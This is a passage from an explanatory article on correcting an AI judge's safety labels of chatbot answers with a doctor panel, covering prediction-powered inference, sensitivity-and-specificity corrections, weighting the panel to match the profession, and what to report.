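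panel estimate = model's rate on all answers + (panel's rate on sample − model's rate on sample) = 18% + (22% − 17%) = 23%

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference. Survey researchers have long used the version for averages, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regressions and other results. The doctors' own 22% is already a fair estimate. The model improves it because it flagged 17% of the sample and 18% overall, which shows that the sample was slightly safer than usual.

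The 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (model's label − panel's label) / size of sample + variance of model's labels / number of answers)

The first term is small when the model usually agrees with the doctors. Suppose the model flagged 60 of the 88 answers the doctors called unsafe and 8 of the 312 they called safe. The margin is then about 3.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for the doctors' 400 labels alone. Without the model, the doctors would need to label about 740 answers to get the same precision.

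The method assumes that the sample and the other answers are of the same kind, which random selection ensures. It also assumes that nobody used the sample to adjust the model. If the company rewrote its prompt until the model agreed with the doctors on these 400 answers, the model's gap would be smaller on them than on the other answers, and the correction would be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses this condition but notes that the result stays valid even when the model is poor.

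A poor model can still widen the margin, so *PPI++* (2023) adds a number, λ, that controls how much the model counts:

panel estimate = panel's rate on sample + λ × (model's rate on all answers − model's rate on sample)

With λ at 0 the company ignores the model, and with λ at 1 it uses the original method. The best value in the example is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 22.8%. According to *PPI++*, choosing λ from the data is essentially never worse than setting it to 0 or 1.

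Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results from two related corrections, one with a similar tuned weight. Both reduced false differences, but they missed many real ones and on average did worse than human labels alone. The guarantees for such methods hold for large samples, and Baumann and colleagues had to work around unstable calculations when they had few human labels. A correction would probably not help much for a company with 100 labels and a rare category.

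### Sampling some answers more heavily

Because most answers are safe, the company may want its doctors to see a larger share of the ones the model flagged. Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues introduced, allows this. It gives every answer a corrected label:

corrected label = predicted label + (doctor's label − predicted label) / chance of selection

If no doctor saw the answer, its corrected label is the prediction. In the full method, a second model makes the predictions from the first model's labels and other details about each answer. To keep the example simple, the company can use its model's label as the prediction, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe.

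Suppose the doctors label 200 of the 1,800 flagged answers and 200 of the other 8,200. The chances of selection are 1 in 9 and 1 in 41. A flagged answer that a doctor calls safe gets a corrected label of 1 + 9 × (0 − 1) = −8. An unflagged answer that a doctor calls unsafe gets 0 + 41 × (1 − 0) = 41. These values make no sense for a single answer, but each one also stands for similar mistakes among answers that no doctor saw. If the doctors overrule 24 of the flags and find 17 unsafe answers that the model had passed, the total is:

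1,800 − (24 × 9) + (17 × 41) = 2,281 unsafe answers, or about 23%

The company can then use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether answers about sleeping pills are unsafe more often than answers about heart drugs. This corrects the false difference described earlier, because the doctors' labels show that the model misses more on one topic. In tests on 18 datasets, Egami and colleagues found little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

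The method requires the company to know each answer's chance of selection, which must be above zero. A company that asks doctors to recheck only the flagged answers breaks this rule, because the other answers have no chance of selection. Very small chances also make the result unstable. In the example, one more unsafe answer among the 200 unflagged ones would raise the total by 41.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

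Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. Their standard correction, from 1978, uses the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

panel estimate = (model's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

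In the company's sample, the model's sensitivity is 60/88, or 68.2%, and its specificity is 304/312, or 97.4%. The estimate is (0.18 + 0.974 − 1) / (0.682 + 0.974 − 1), or about 23.5%.

| What the company uses | Estimate of panel's rate | 95% margin | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 18% | ±0.8 points | The model's mistakes cancel out |
| Doctors' 400 labels alone | 22% | ±4.1 points | The 400 answers are a random sample |
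| Prediction-powered inference | 23% | ±3.0 points | The model's average gap is the same on the sample and the rest |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 23.5% | ±4.2 points | The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the sample and the rest |

The uncorrected figure has the narrowest margin of error but is the least accurate. The correction by sensitivity and specificity is no more precise here than the doctors' labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples this correction always has a greater variance than prediction-powered inference.

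Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives better results than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer has to be right at least 85% of the time, even in the best case. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, although the strongest came close. The older GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier test.

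The correction works better than adding the old gap when the company reuses its sample. Suppose an improved chatbot gives fewer unsafe answers next month, and the model flags only 10% of the chatbot's answers. If the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the corrected rate of unsafe answers is (0.10 + 0.974 − 1) / 0.656, or about 11%. Adding the old gap of 5 points would give 15%, which is too high because the model misses about a third of unsafe answers, and a third of a smaller number is fewer misses.

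The judge's error rates may well change, though, because a different chatbot can make mistakes that are harder to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is the denominator in the formula. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and a useless one has 0. Google's Gemma 4 31B marked two smaller models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In mathematics its J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other, but in biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler used the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' biology results, one comparison favoured the worse model with high confidence.

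Because the formula divides by J, a low J also magnifies any error in the correction. A 1-point error in the numerator moves the company's estimate by 1.5 points, but would move it by more than 5 if J were 0.18. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each chatbot before reusing a sample, which reduces the savings.

Some companies only need to show that the unsafe rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit into the highest rate at which the model may flag answers:

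highest permitted rate = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × limit − 1.645 × standard error

The false alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity, or 2.6% here. The standard error combines the uncertainty in the model's overall rate, its sensitivity and its false alarm rate. The number 1.645 caps the risk of approving an unsafe chatbot at 5%. For a limit of 30%, the model may flag up to 19.5% of answers. It flagged 18%, so the company can claim that fewer than 30% are unsafe. For a limit of 25%, the model may flag only up to 16.6%, so the company can't claim that fewer than 25% are unsafe, even though its best estimate is 23%. If the company hadn't corrected the 18% for the model's errors, it would have claimed with confidence that fewer than 20% of answers were unsafe.

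Most of the uncertainty in this test comes from the sensitivity, which was estimated from only 88 unsafe answers. Feng and colleagues found that every practical method lost a good deal of power because it had to estimate the judge's error rates. They accept that versions of prediction-powered inference are more powerful than their own test, but their test shows what kind of mistake the judge makes.

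### What these corrections take for granted

Every method so far treats the doctors' labels as correct. Lee and colleagues say they assume people either agree or have already settled their differences. If all 20 doctors overlook the same dangerous drug interaction, the corrected estimate leaves it out too.

Answers that allow two defensible labels need different treatment. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and three doctoral students labelled the texts from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and both had trouble with the same ambiguous texts. The paper therefore proposes reporting a range that doesn't assume every text has a single right label. In a simple version, the company might find that 12 of the 88 answers labelled unsafe could just as well be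 labelled safe, and that 8 of those labelled safe could be labelled unsafe. The panel's rate on the sample would then lie between 19% and 24%, and the corrected estimate between 20% and 25%.

A larger sample of answers can't close the gap between the panel and the profession either, since the same 20 doctors would label it.

### Weighting the panel to match the profession

To estimate what the profession would say, the company needs separate results for its hospital and community doctors. Hospital doctors labelled 320 of the 400 answers and called 61 unsafe (19%). Community doctors labelled the other 80 and called 27 unsafe (34%). The model flagged about 17% of the answers in both sets, so the correction raises each group's rate by 1 point. Suppose official figures show that 60% of the profession works in the community:

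| | Hospital doctors | Community doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of panel | 80% | 20% |
| Share of profession | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected unsafe rate | 20% | 35% |
| Weight | 0.5 | 3 |

The panel's 23% is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 35%. With the profession's shares, the estimate becomes 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 35% = 29%. The two gaps introduced at the start now have numbers:

model result − population result = (18% − 23%) + (23% − 29%) = −5 − 6 = −11 percentage points

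The first correction removes the 5 points and leaves the 6, because it uses no information about doctors outside the panel.

This weighting is called post-stratification. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel, so a community doctor gets 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The company should apply the weights to individual labels, before any majority vote.

Weighting has a price, because the result now depends heavily on four people. Survey researchers express this as an effective number of raters:

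effective raters = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = (16 × 0.5 + 4 × 3)² / (16 × 0.5² + 4 × 3²) = 400 / 40 = 10

The weighted panel of 20 is about as informative as 10 doctors chosen in the right proportions. If strictness varies among doctors in the same group by a standard deviation of 8 points, as in the earlier example, the choice of doctors adds a standard error of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for 20 doctors in the right proportions. With chance variation in which answers they saw included, the 29% estimate has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The whole adjustment depends on the 15-point difference between the groups, which is only about twice its standard error.

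Quota recruitment avoids most of this loss by setting the number of places for each group in advance. A panel of 8 hospital and 12 community doctors needs no weights, so it counts as a full 20 raters. A panel with ten of each would count as about 19 after weighting, but would make it easier to compare the groups. With the original 80:20 mix, the company would need 40 doctors to match a panel of 20 recruited by quota.

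When the labels will train a model, the company can copy some of them, as Eckman and colleagues did in their simulation. Their method, population-aligned instance replication, multiplies the weights by a constant to get convenient whole numbers, here 1 and 6. The company then adds five copies of every community label, which gives 480 community labels and 320 hospital labels, a split of 60:40. On tweets that divided people, the method showed signs of helping with hate speech as well as offensive language. The copies contain no new opinions, so counting them as real labels makes the result look more precise than it is.

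Weighting can't help a group with no members on the panel, since any weight times zero people is zero. If no community doctor had taken part, the company would know only that hospital doctors call 20% of answers unsafe. Community doctors could call anything from none to all of them unsafe:

lowest = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0% = 8%
highest = 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 100% = 68%

The company could narrow the range by assuming, for example, that community doctors' rate lies between 10% and 50%. The profession's rate would then be between 14% and 38%, but the company should tell readers that this narrower range depends on an assumption. It could also get a figure by telling a model to answer as a community doctor, but nobody could check that figure without asking real community doctors.

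### When volunteers differ from their colleagues

Weighting treats the four community doctors on the panel as typical of all community doctors. The error that remains afterwards is:

remaining error = sum over groups of: group's share of profession × (volunteers' rate − whole group's rate)

Suppose the four community doctors volunteered because they distrust chatbots. They call 35% of the answers unsafe, but community doctors in general would call only 25% unsafe. If the hospital doctors are typical, the profession's true rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 25% = 23%, which the unweighted panel happens to match. Weighting would raise the estimate to 29%, 6 points too high. The company couldn't tell from its data whether the four were typical.

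Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only when the traits are related to the labels, and they recommend looking for traits that also affect who takes part. Weighting by a trait unrelated to the labels makes the estimate less precise without reducing bias. For the company, a doctor's attitude to AI may matter more than age or sex. But medical regulators don't publish figures on the profession's attitudes to AI, so the company would need a good survey of doctors.

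Better recruitment is a more direct remedy. The company could draw names at random from the medical register, pay enough to attract busy doctors and count how many decline. Random invitations aren't enough if few people accept, as happened in the English panel study by Carpenter and colleagues. When doctors decline, the company could ask them to label just five answers instead. If these doctors are clearly more lenient than the volunteers, the company will know which way its estimate is probably wrong.

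### What to report

The company should name its target population and say where the population figures came from. It should describe how it recruited the panel, how many people declined, and how many members each group had before weighting. It should also report the weighted and unweighted results and the effective number of raters.

The report should show agreement separately for each group. In the example, the average gap of 5 points hides a large difference between groups: the model's rate on the sample was 2 points below that of hospital doctors and 17 points below that of community doctors. To show how often doctors in the same group agree with each other, the company would need several members of each group to label some of the same answers.

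The company should report the model's sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error, separately for each chatbot it compares. Baumann and colleagues also recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and listing every combination tried. In their study, someone free to pick among the models and prompts could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

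The wording of the main claim should then match the evidence:

| Evidence | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Model's labels only | Our model flagged 18% of 10,000 answers as unsafe. |
| A random sample labelled by the panel | Our 20 doctors, 16 of them from hospitals, would call about 23% of the answers unsafe. |
| The same sample, weighted by workplace | Practising doctors would call about 29% unsafe, if our four community doctors are typical. |
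| A panel with no community doctors | Our hospital doctors would call about 20% unsafe. We did not ask community doctors. |
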